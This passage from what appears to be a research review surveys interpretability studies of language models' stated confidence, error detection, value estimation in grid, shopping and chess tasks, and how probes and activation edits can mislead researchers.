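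Kumaran and colleagues describe retrieval from the line break as the dominant pathway in their settings, but not the only one. With the longer prompt, 70% of ratings changed when no later position could receive information from the answer, and 40% still changed when only the line break could. The 24.3% recovery in the patching experiment also suggests that much of the information travels by other routes.

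They also conclude that Gemma computes its confidence automatically, before it has any sign that a rating will be needed. This is less certain, because the prompt opens with a statement that Gemma will see a question and its own earlier answer, which could itself lead the model to assess the answer. The experiments show that the signal precedes the request for a rating, but not that it forms whenever Gemma answers a question.

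The main pattern also held for ratings from 0 to 100, for mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions, and for Qwen 2.5 7B, though steering had weaker effects in Qwen. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, patching and swapping at the line break worked but ablation did not. Probes could also read the rating from the reasoning text, most accurately at its last token, so the model could probably still retrieve its confidence from that text when the line break was ablated.

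### What the signal contains

An early signal might still only summarize token probabilities. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues calculated six measures from the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens: the mean, minimum, maximum, variance, first token's value and last token's value. Together these explained 10.0% of the variance in Gemma's stated confidence. Adding the activations at the line break explained a further 38.0%. Editing the last position before the answer, whose activations produce the answer's first token, had no effect on the ratings. The researchers conclude that stated confidence reflects a separate and richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

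The results are good evidence that Gemma's confidence ratings are not a simple readout of token probabilities. They are weaker evidence that Gemma evaluates its answers soundly, because ratings can vary for reasons unrelated to correctness. For example, if Gemma gave higher ratings on sport than on chemistry regardless of its accuracy in each, the subject of the question would explain variance in the ratings that token probabilities did not, but the ratings would be less reliable as a result.

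Gemma's stated confidence predicted correctness slightly worse than the mean token probability did on these questions, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. A richer evaluation might be expected to predict it better. The stated confidence was still informative and reasonably well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.12. The extra variance could be a mixture of useful assessment and irrelevant influences, and these figures don't show how much of each it contains.

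The six measures cover only the tokens Gemma chose, so they also leave out whether the remaining probability went to one likely alternative or to a hundred unlikely ones. A rating that depended on this information would look like a separate evaluation in the analysis, even though the information came from the process that produced the answer.

### Confidence in wrong answers

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of models' overconfidence. They asked two models with about 3 billion parameters, from the Qwen and Llama families, to answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, they made a second prompt with the right answer in its place. They measured how strongly a model leaned towards high confidence by taking the average logit of six high numbers (from 70 to 99) and subtracting the average logit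 of six low ones (from 0 to 30), using the first token of each number.

They then selected the cases where inserting the right answer sharply reduced this leaning. They traced the connections responsible with a gradient method similar to the one Feldhus and colleagues used for ratings. About 3,000 connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, reproduced at least 70% of the effect. Without them, the leaning towards high confidence fell by 74% to 79%. The most important components were in the middle and late layers, and many were the same for all three sets of questions.

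The selected cases do not clearly show distortion. A model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia should rate "Sydney" highly and lower its rating when researchers replace the answer with "Canberra", because it is judging both answers faithfully against what it learned. Zhao and colleagues have better evidence of distortion from controls in which they substituted other answers. They report that the circuit responded to whichever answer the prompt contained, largely regardless of whether it was correct. They conclude that the circuit may add high confidence by default.

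Editing the circuit greatly improved calibration. On one set of questions, replacing the activations of Llama's ten main components with averages reduced its ECE from 0.570 to 0.018. However, a model can get a low ECE by giving every answer the same low rating. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), helps to detect this. A model that is right a fifth of the time and always says "20%" has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16. After the edit, Llama's Brier score was 0.161. A milder edit, which subtracted half of an "overconfidence" vector, left a higher ECE (0.063) but a lower Brier score (0.146), so it probably preserved more of the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

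Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that models have accurate information about their chances of success but don't use it when they state their confidence. They studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5 7B, one probe predicted how often the model solved a problem over 50 attempts, and another predicted its stated confidence. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 would mean the same direction and −1 the opposite). After they removed ten directions that predicted accuracy, a new probe for stated confidence had at least 96% of the original's predictive power.

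This is consistent with the results from Gemma, because the tasks were different. Miao and Ungar asked models to rate their chance of solving a problem without solving it, so there was no answer to evaluate. A model could be bad at that prediction and still notice mistakes in an answer it has already written.

When the prompt asked for a rating and a solution together, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy became opposed, with a cosine similarity of −0.63. Miao and Ungar attribute this to interference from reasoning, but the prompt asked for the rating first and they recorded the activations before the model had written anything, so no written reasoning could have interfered. At most, being asked to solve the problem too changed the rating.

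They also raised and lowered stated confidence by steering. In Llama, average confidence on mathematics problems went from 18% to 86%. They built their steering vector with prompts that dictated a level of confidence, such as telling the model to stay below 20 for most problems, so the vector may encode compliance with an instruction to state a low number. Kumaran and colleagues took their vector from ratings Gemma gave without such instructions, so their result is better evidence about the confidence Gemma ordinarily reports.

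### Acting on confidence

If confidence is more than words a model produces, it might also affect what the model does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o first had to choose one of four answers, and the researchers measured its confidence by the probability of its choice, rescaled to improve calibration. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option of not answering.

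GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. It abstained more often when its earlier confidence had been low, and about half the time when that confidence was 77%. Confidence predicted abstaining about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or wording did. Even so, abstaining was only loosely connected to confidence. Accuracy rose from 63.7% when GPT-4o had to answer every question to 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer. Its rescaled confidence separated right answers from wrong ones very well (AUROC 0.90), so answering only the 43% of questions with the highest confidence should have raised accuracy far more.

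The causal evidence comes from steering Gemma 3 27B. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. But the researchers built the steering vector by contrasting cases in which the best answer was much more probable than the abstain option with cases in which it was only slightly more probable, so the vector may partly encode a preference for abstaining. A further analysis attributed 67% of the steering effect to a shift in confidence, but its measure of that shift also includes the abstain option's probability. A change in that probability is nearly the same as a change in how often Gemma abstains, which the analysis was supposed to explain.

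The results for verbal confidence avoid this problem. In a separate prompt, the researchers showed each model its first answer and asked for a rating in words. In all four models they analysed, this rating helped to predict abstaining even after accounting for token probabilities, although it predicted whether the answer was right less well than those probabilities did. The rating and the decision to abstain therefore seem to draw on shared information beyond the probability of the chosen option. That information need not be a good guide to whether the answer is right. In Gemma, a probe on the activations before the answer predicted both kinds of confidence fairly well but could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59.

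The researchers also told GPT-4o to abstain if it was less than *T*% confident, and varied *T*. Abstentions rose with *T*, but GPT-4o was more cautious than instructed. When its measured confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a *T* of about 46. Gemma hardly responded to the same instruction until the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and picked the most effective one.

### Noticing and correcting errors

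A model can also find its mistakes by evaluating its answers. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, judged whether each answer was correct, and then answered again. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. It accepted 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

Token probabilities alone could not explain which of its wrong answers Gemma rejected. Among those answers, the mean token probability predicted Gemma's verdict no better than chance (AUROC 0.48), while the confidence Gemma had stated earlier predicted it fairly well (0.74). A probe at the line break after the answer did much better (0.96), even though the request for a verdict came later in the prompt, which shows that the verdict was largely settled before the request. The probe's accuracy doesn't mean the verdicts were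 correct, since Gemma usually accepted its wrong answers.

Patching confirmed that the line break can carry this information. When the researchers corrupted the answer, Gemma could no longer separate right answers from wrong ones, and restoring the line break at layer 30 recovered about 74% of this ability. But ablating the line break alone had almost no effect, because the last token of the answer held much of the same information.

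Gemma changed nearly all the wrong answers it had rejected, and about a third of its changed answers were right. Kumaran and colleagues argue that this requires a process with its own access to the model's knowledge, since Gemma always gave its most probable answer and so could not have improved through random sampling. But some of the corrections may have a simpler explanation, which is that Gemma rejected its first answer and then gave the one that had been second most probable. A probe at the line break weakly predicted which new answers would be right (AUROC 0.61), which no combination of Gemma's stated confidence and token probabilities could do.

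### Model size and the wording of the request

Some models give almost the same confidence rating to every answer. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven models 524 trivia questions and told them to add their confidence as a percentage. On average, the models gave 95% or more on 91.7% of the questions, and two of them never went below 50%. Most of these ratings can fairly be called conventional phrases, but they still carried some information, because their average across the models varied with how hard each question was.

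Size does not seem to explain the difference from Gemma 3 27B. One of the seven models, Qwen2.5 7B, was also in Kumaran and colleagues' study of verbal confidence, where it used a range of categories and was well calibrated. The table compares the two studies' results on TriviaQA questions.

| Model | Request for confidence | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Ten categories, in a separate prompt | 0.71 |
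| Gemma 3 27B | 0 to 100, in a separate prompt | 0.73 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Ten categories, in a separate prompt | 0.65 |
| Seven models, 3B to 9B | Percentage, in the same reply as the answer | 0.53 to 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Percentage, in the same reply as the answer | 0.55 |

The wording of the request clearly affects how widely the ratings spread. It may have less effect on how well they separate right answers from wrong ones, since Qwen's AUROC with the more elaborate prompt is within the range Cacioli found with the simple one. AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so a few lower ones can raise it above 0.5 even if nearly all the others are the same. The improvement may come from asking for the rating separately from the answer. When Cacioli used the ten categories but had the models give the answer and the rating in the same reply, five of the seven got fewer than 5% of the questions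 right.

Model size probably matters too. The difference between the two sizes of Gemma is larger than the difference between the two request formats for Gemma 3 27B, though the 4-billion-parameter model also had the less favourable prompt. Both models may form some assessment of an answer, but the smaller model's rating may reflect less of that assessment. This would be the mixed case, in which a model evaluates but reports badly, and it would be consistent with both the early signal in Gemma 3 27B and the near-constant ratings of small models.

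The results for the smaller Gemma in Cacioli's *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) support this explanation. The model's stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, but the spread of its probabilities over possible first tokens had an AUROC of 0.70, and a probe on its middle layers reached 0.84. The probe was trained on answers marked right or wrong, so it may have done some of the evaluating itself. The token probabilities involved no such training, so the model had usable information about its accuracy that its ratings didn't reflect.

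Cacioli then trained the model to state confidence that matched how often it got each question right in ten attempts. The first version, planned in advance, failed because it left out the questions the model usually got wrong, so nearly all the training examples had high confidence. A second version included them, and the AUROC of stated confidence rose to 0.77 on new questions. The model now almost always gave a confidence of 5% or 95%. It was right on 22% of the answers it rated 5% and 77% of those it rated 95%. Its accuracy also fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. A small model can therefore learn to state a confidence that depends on its chance of being right, but training may have created this connection, not just uncovered an existing one.

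## Whether models rank possible actions by expected outcome

A model rates its confidence in an answer it has already written, but when it acts, for example by shopping on a website, it has to compare actions before it knows their results. In reinforcement learning, an action's value is the future reward an agent can expect after taking it. An agent that computed these values could choose the action with the highest value.

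In a maze, an action's value can be minus the number of steps left to the goal after taking it. For example, an agent might be in a five-by-five grid, in the second row from the bottom and the second column from the left, with the goal three cells above it. The cell directly above the agent is free but has obstacles to its left, right and top.

| Move | Distance if there were no obstacles | Steps that really remain | Action value |
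|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 2 | 8 | −8 |
| Right | 4 | 6 | −6 |
| Left | 4 | 8 | −8 |
| Down | 4 | 8 | −8 |

The first column of numbers is the Manhattan distance, which counts the rows and columns between two cells. It favours going up, into a dead end, although the best move is to go right. An agent that followed it would go up, come back down and go up again until it ran out of time.

### Scores that guide a search

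Search programs have long used rough estimates like the Manhattan distance. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) describes the standard scheme, in which a program adds the distance to a state, *g*, to an estimate of the distance from there to the goal, *h*, and uses the total to decide which state to explore next. If *h* never overestimates, the search algorithm A* finds the shortest path. The Manhattan distance never overestimates, so A* would explore the dead end in the example, give up on it and still find the best route. An agent that acts on every score immediately cannot recover from a misleading one in this way.

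*Tree of Thoughts* (2023) brought this approach to language models. The model proposes several possible next reasoning steps and rates how promising each partial solution is. A search program then decides which to continue. Sharon points out that these ratings come from patterns the model has learned, not from a rule designed for the problem. Nothing guarantees that they never overestimate.

Early results on how well models judge candidate plans were mixed. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (2024) found that tree search worked well when an oracle that had the right answers judged the plans. Most open models of the time were mediocre judges, and GPT-4 was the best of those tested. *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search* (2025) has the model write its reasons before it estimates a state's value.

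Reasoning models also search without an external program, by writing about possible futures before they choose. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, tested whether models act on this lookahead in the board game four-in-a-row. They used GPT-5 to turn 9,696 passages of reasoning from 14 models into trees of the moves each model had considered. They then compared rules for predicting which move the model chose. All the rules scored positions with a weighted count of features such as three pieces in a row, much like Shannon's chess formula. One rule scored the final position in each line of play the model had written about, then worked backwards, assuming each player would pick the best reply. A "myopic" rule scored only the position right after each candidate move.

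The myopic rule predicted the moves better for every model the researchers could fit. On turns where the two rules disagreed, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. Earlier research on human players had found the opposite. However, the scores came from the researchers' formula, not from the models. The full-tree rule would predict badly even for a model that used its lookahead if that model valued distant positions differently from the formula or wrote about only some of the opponent's replies. In a more direct test, the researchers deleted paragraphs of the reasoning and found that the choice depended mostly on the text about immediate moves.

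### Evaluating chess positions

Chess allows a more exact check, because engines such as Stockfish give reliable values in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six language models for such values, and five of the models answered without reasoning first. Averaged over five sets of positions, the models' differences from Stockfish ranged from 330 centipawns for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 736 for Grok 4.1 Fast. On opening positions from real games, Claude and GPT-5.1 were off by only about 113. But most opening positions are fairly even, so a model that always answered 0 might have done nearly as well.

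The researchers also changed positions in ways that should not affect their value. GPT-5.1's scores for the same position in standard chess notation and in prose were within 300 centipawns of each other in 97.4% of cases. When the researchers swapped the left and right sides of the board, this fell to 73.2%. When they rotated boards without pawns by 180 degrees, it was at most 10.6% for any model. Many of these failures came from misreading the board. The models declined to score 1,367 of the rotated positions, and in 818 of these cases they gave the false reason that one side had more than one king.

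One of the tests comes close to measuring action values. It used pairs of positions one random move apart, with Stockfish scores that differed by at least 80 centipawns. From one position to the other, the size of the change in GPT-5.1's score differed from that in Stockfish's by 298 centipawns on average, and the other models did worse. Errors of about three pawns are larger than the differences between most sensible moves, so these scores would be of little use for choosing a move. *ChessQA* (2025) sets an easier task, in which a model only has to pick the closest of five values from −400 to 400. Hu and colleagues note that the models tested on it still had persistent weaknesses.

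More recent models choose moves well, whether or not their stated scores are good. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimates ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a scale where the median grandmaster has 2730. The paper's own model, QUEEN, reached 2697 and also states an evaluation in pawns. But QUEEN is a small language model connected to Leela, a chess network that plays at a nearly superhuman level without search, so the evaluations QUEEN states may come from Leela.

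Access to a strong evaluator's activations was not enough for QUEEN to choose good moves. It could read Leela's activations from the start, but its rating was only 1782 before seven rounds of training on explanations built from its own analysis of the moves ahead.

### When the probe is right and the model is wrong

A language model might have the same problem with information in its activations. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Represented but Not Used*, using two sizes of Qwen2.5 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B.

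Their first task used 1,400 grid maps like the one above. The agent saw only the four neighbouring cells, and at each step the prompt listed its position, the goal and every cell it had seen. The researchers defined a move's value as the negative of the shortest remaining distance on this partial map, counting unseen cells as free. They trained a linear probe on 1,200 of the maps to predict the values of all four moves from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

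The second task used a simulated shop, where the model had to find and buy a product that matched a request. No formula gives the value of clicking on a product, so the researchers estimated it by having the model continue from each click 40 separate times and averaging the final rewards. They compared products that the model often chose, and trained a probe to predict which of two had the higher average.

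The table shows how often the probe and the model's own choice were right in the same situations.

| Task | Model | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Qwen2.5 7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid | GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid | Qwen2.5 32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Shop | Qwen2.5 7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
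| Shop | GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| Shop | Qwen2.5 32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

In the grid, the probe was right at least 97.9% of the time, including in states where an obstacle made the Manhattan distance misleading. The smaller Qwen chose a best move only 41.4% of the time and reached the goal on 12.6% of the maps. In the shop, the models preferred the better product in about half of the pairs, which is no better than chance. The pairs were probably close calls for the models, because each contained two products that the model often picked. The probes were still right in 80% to 84% of them.

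Luo and colleagues call this gap value-policy dissociation, where a policy is an agent's way of choosing actions. Some of the models' errors in the grid may reflect a different standard. The prompt told them that an unknown cell "does not mean free", but the researchers treated it as free when computing their values, so a cautious model could have avoided a move that the researchers counted as best. This is unlikely to explain most of the errors, though, because the smaller Qwen went back and forth between the same two actions at some point in 81% of its attempts.

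Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, found a similar gap in a simpler judgement, whether an action is valid. They trained versions of Gemma 2 to write plans for tasks such as stacking blocks. For some of these models, output probabilities separated valid from invalid actions poorly, but probes on the models' activations could still tell them apart. A valid action can still be useless, so this result doesn't show that the models represented which actions were better.

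### Pushing the model towards the better action

If a model based its choices on the ranking that the probe reads, pushing its activations along the probe's direction should change those choices. Luo and colleagues found that pushes scaled to match the intended change in value had little effect. Stronger pushes in the same direction changed the model's choices at some layers, but not consistently.

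They then learned a different direction from changes that occur naturally. For the grid, they wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one cell was an obstacle or free. For each pair *i*, they recorded the change in the activations, Δ*h*<sub>*i*</sub>, and the change in the four values according to the probe, Δ*v*<sub>*i*</sub>. They looked for the matrix *B* that best predicts the first from the second, by minimizing the sum of

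‖Δ*h*<sub>*i*</sub> − *B*Δ*v*<sub>*i*</sub>‖²

plus a penalty that keeps *B* small. Multiplying *B* by a desired change in value gives the edit to add to the activations. A probe's direction shows where value can be read, whereas this edit approximates how the activations usually change when values do. In the shop, the researchers used the differences between two products in place of the differences between two prompts.

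These edits shifted the models' preferences more consistently, mainly in later layers. Neither random edits of the same size nor edits from a shuffled version of the method reproduced the pattern. When the researchers used the probe to pick the better action and the edit to push the model towards it, the larger Qwen's average reward in the shop rose from 0.358 to 0.452. The smaller Qwen reached the goal on 30 of 100 test maps, up from 14, and the other models also improved on both tasks.

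Some of the gains in the grid may have come from replaced moves rather than from the edits. When the model chose a move into a known obstacle or off the grid, the researchers substituted the valid move that the probe scored highest, so the probe's scores determined those moves directly. The gains were also surprisingly small. An agent that always took the move the probe scored highest would probably have reached nearly every reachable goal, but the smaller Qwen still failed on 70 maps with the probe's help.

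### Predicting success

An agent could also estimate how likely it is to succeed from where it is now, without comparing actions. Reinforcement learning uses such an estimate as a baseline. If a model solves a problem 80% of the time, a correct answer is 0.2 better than expected and a wrong one is 0.8 worse. Training adjusts the model in proportion to these differences. Some training methods use a second language model, called a critic, to predict the baseline.

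Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, replaced the critic with a linear probe on the model's own activations. In tests on four models of 1.5 to 120 billion parameters, the probe predicted average success about as well as a separately trained critic of the same size as the model, and often better. Since a linear probe can do far less evaluation of its own than a critic can, this result suggests that most of the evaluation must already be present in the activations. But the comparison favoured the probe, which also received activations from the end of an attempted solution and measures of how uncertain the model had been while writing it. This information isn't available when a model first reads a problem.

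Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained small neural networks as probes to predict whether a model would succeed before it wrote the first word of its answer. They found that the probes needed fewer than 1% of the activations in a layer, which they call "value neurons". Across four models and two sets of problems, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.52 for the models' stated confidence. Question length alone reached 0.62, and for one model it beat the probes on both sets. The probes used layers 2 to 4, where a model has done little processing, so they may have detected surface signs of a hard question.

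Setting the value neurons in a single early layer to zero reduced one model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. This shows that the model depends on the value neurons, but not that it uses them as an estimate of success. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the value neurons may overlap with unusually large activations, and removing those could damage a model's reasoning for other reasons.

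The same researchers also trained probes to predict how much each paragraph of a solution had raised or lowered the chance of success. Unlike a single estimate per problem, these predictions can be used to rank possible next steps. The researchers had three models write four versions of each next paragraph and kept the one the probe scored highest. Average accuracy was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when the version was chosen at random and 67.3% when it was chosen using the model's own estimate of whether each version was correct. Here too, the probe ranked the options better than the model's own output did.

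### A ranking or only a map

These gaps have two main explanations. The model may rank its options but not act on the ranking. Or it may store only the facts, such as a map of the grid, and the probe may have learned from its training labels how to calculate the ranking from those facts.

The models store the map. Luo and colleagues trained other probes to label all 25 cells as free, blocked or unknown, and these got the whole map right in 72% to 80% of states. The prompt lists the known cells, so the model only has to carry them forward. If the activations held only a separate mark for each cell, a linear probe could still partly work out the value of a move. In the example at the start, it could rank the upward move low by taking a point off that move's score for each of the three obstacles. But it could not get the distances right, because it would have to add a fixed number of steps for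 each obstacle. With the top obstacle in place, 4 steps remain after the upward move if at least one side is open, and 8 if both sides are blocked. An obstacle on one side therefore adds either no steps or four, depending on whether the other side is blocked. If a probe gets such distances right, the model must have already combined some of the information about separate cells, but a correct ranking alone doesn't show this.

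The researchers also tested distances directly and found that a linear probe could predict the distance to the goal from every cell in the grid, not just from those next to the agent. It did much better than the Manhattan distance on "detour cells", where known obstacles lengthen the route. But this is a weak test, because the Manhattan distance is wrong on every detour cell by definition. It is also unclear how many test states required considering several obstacles together. Often the only complication may have been one obstacle straight ahead, which the prompt reported separately. A harder comparison would have been a linear probe trained on the map, the agent's position and the goal, without any of the model's processing.

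The results from the shop give less support to the first explanation. A simple measure of how many distinctive words a product shares with the request already predicted well which product was better. The shop probe may therefore have learned to score products higher for matching words that the model had merely registered.

Pushing along the probe's direction should do little whether the model has a ranking it does not use or has no ranking at all, so the steering results do not separate the two explanations. The more successful edits are also ambiguous, because the paired grid prompts differed in an obstacle as well as in the values of the moves. Luo and colleagues say they do not assume that only value information changed. An edit learned from such pairs might make the model behave as though a cell were blocked and avoid it without comparing any values.

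A trained system can predict a better outcome from one move and still play another. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studies a version of the chess network Leela, which has one output for choosing moves and another for predicting who will win. It examines thousands of puzzles in which the correct move was the network's first choice at some middle layer but not at the end. In 97.0% of these, Leela's prediction of the winner was better for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it chose. Because this prediction is one of the network's own outputs, no probe had to be trained to find it. Most of the correct moves involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. When steered away from its preference for safety, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

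However, Leela made those predictions when given the board that follows each move, and it did not have those boards as input when it chose. The correct move appears in its middle layers, which is better evidence that it had found the solution before choosing. Leela is also not a language model, and its developers trained it explicitly to predict results, which nobody did with Qwen.

Language models can also choose badly because they learn by imitation. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) reports that weak earlier moves lead chess-playing language models to predict weaker ones. A model predicting a poor player's next move should not give the best move, even if it represents which move is best. This could explain some of the errors in the shop, where the prompt included the model's earlier actions. It is less likely to explain errors in the grid, where the prompt listed the cells the agent had seen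 but not its moves.

For the grid, the detour results suggest that the models compute something about distances beyond the stored map. It is less certain that they ever turn this into a ranking of moves. Even if they do, the ranking meets the standard for computing a score only if it causes the output, and it did not in the states where only the probe was right.

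## How interpretability results can mislead, and what test would decide

In the grid and the shop, it was unclear whether the model had ranked its options or the probe had learned to rank them. Other ways of studying activations raise a similar doubt, because the tool may help create the score that researchers find.

### Probes that learn the task

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested how much a probe can learn by itself. The ordinary task was to identify each word's part of speech, out of 45 possible labels, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and used it wherever the word occurred, so "the" might always count as a verb. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe can only get them right by recognizing the word and memorizing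 its label.

A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The neural network could learn almost any labelling, but the two probes would have seemed equally informative to anyone who compared only their accuracy on the real labels. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and hardly changed its accuracy on the real labels.

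*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these random labels are unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorization. A probe that memorizes poorly may still combine features well, which is the greater worry with judges. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to indicate that the activations genuinely encode the property. But a probe that detects only length can also have high selectivity, just as it can succeed against shuffled ratings.

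Studies of judges usually shuffle the human ratings among all the texts, which is an easy control to beat. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses stricter controls on activations taken from different points in a model's written reasoning. One gives all activations from the same point a single random label, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing the point. Another shuffles the real labels among activations from the same point, and all 50 of the study's main probes beat this control.

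The same idea would help with Haldar and colleagues' summaries, which came from 16 systems. Researchers could give each system a random quality score and see whether a probe can predict it for new summaries. They could also shuffle the expert ratings within each system. If a probe predicted the real ratings clearly better than the shuffled ones, it would be detecting more than a system's style.

### Edits that put a model in an unnatural state

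Experiments that edit activations avoid some of these problems, but they assume that the edited activations resemble ones the model could produce by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that this assumption can easily fail. Suppose that natural activations have two coordinates and fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. They also found that three common editing methods produce activations unlike the natural ones in practice.

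An edit of this kind can produce the expected answer through a mechanism that natural inputs don't use. Grant and colleagues give the example of a small network in which three internal units feed the output, and a positive total means "class A". Natural inputs from class A activate only the first or second unit, and those from class B activate none. When they added the average difference between the classes to two inputs from class B, the network put both in class A, but one of them only through the third unit, which no natural input activates. Researchers make many steering vectors for ratings from the same kind of average difference.

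Some departures from natural activations may not matter, because later layers may ignore the part that changed. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far edited activations are from natural ones and repeating the edits in other contexts. They also added a penalty that keeps edited activations close to the average of natural ones with the intended values. In a Llama-based model, a small penalty brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without making the edits less accurate. They caution that staying close to natural activations makes hidden routes less likely but does not rule them out.

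### Directions that only seem to carry a value

A researcher can also find a direction that controls the output even though the model doesn't use it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains this with a network that has three hidden units and repeats its input. The first and third units hold the input, and the second always holds 0. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the first unit has no effect.

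With an input of 3, the units are (3, 0, 3) and the output is 3. Suppose a researcher tries to make the network behave as if the input were 7 by patching along a direction that combines the first two units equally. The units become (5, 2, 3), and the output is (2 × 2) + 3 = 7, as intended. But the third unit, which normally carries the input to the output, still holds 3. The patch works because it uses the difference in the first unit between the two inputs to change the second. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second can affect it, but normally stays at 0 whatever the input.

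Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in the language model GPT-2 Small. Given an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands over some milk, the model names Mary as the recipient. The researchers trained a direction in one multilayer perceptron to make the model favour the wrong name. Patching along it removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, although patching the whole multilayer perceptron slightly strengthened that preference. After they took out the part of the direction that cannot affect the component's output, the effect fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, with an effect of 140.7% before and 127.5% after. (Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.)

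Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a more general version of the problem, in which both of the combined directions may be active in ordinary runs. They looked for the carry in two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves carrying a 1, and 18 + 11 does not, so replacing the first sum's carry with the second's should change the answer to 81. They trained a linear map to find activations that had this effect, and it worked well on new sums. But when they removed the two dimensions the map had found, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%.

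Llama therefore hardly needed those dimensions to add. The map had linked two unrelated directions, one that separates sums with a carry from sums without one and another that changes the answer. The same method could make the carry change answers by amounts other than 10, which no correct procedure for addition would do. In another test, a text's subject (food or entertainment) controlled whether the model treated the text as positive or negative. A researcher using this method on a judge might wrongly conclude that it rates essays by topic.

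The small drop in accuracy could understate the role of these dimensions, because other components sometimes compensate after an ablation. But an edit that produces the right change is weaker evidence if the researcher trained it to produce that change.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

Even a sound edit may give a result that fits more than one explanation. Suppose a network scores texts by the rule 2A + B − C, where A, B and C are features of the text. It might double A, add B and subtract C, or it might work out A + B and A − C separately and add them. Changing A, B or C has the same effect on the score either way. Only changing an intermediate result, such as A + B, would show whether the network computes it.

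*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Méloux and colleagues showing that researchers can match many algorithms to the same network. Different search methods can also select different circuit connections for the same behaviour, so Feldhus and colleagues traced the circuits of two of their judges again with a second method. It found the same shared evaluator in the middle and late layers, and the match was far closer than chance would predict. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even if a network and an algorithm agree under every corresponding edit, this agreement may not show where the network represents each quantity.

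To avoid being misled, researchers can first write down the rival explanations, then choose edits for which those explanations predict different results. If several explanations fit the results, researchers can claim only what those explanations have in common. Some differences between explanations don't matter here, since both ways of working out 2A + B − C compute a score.

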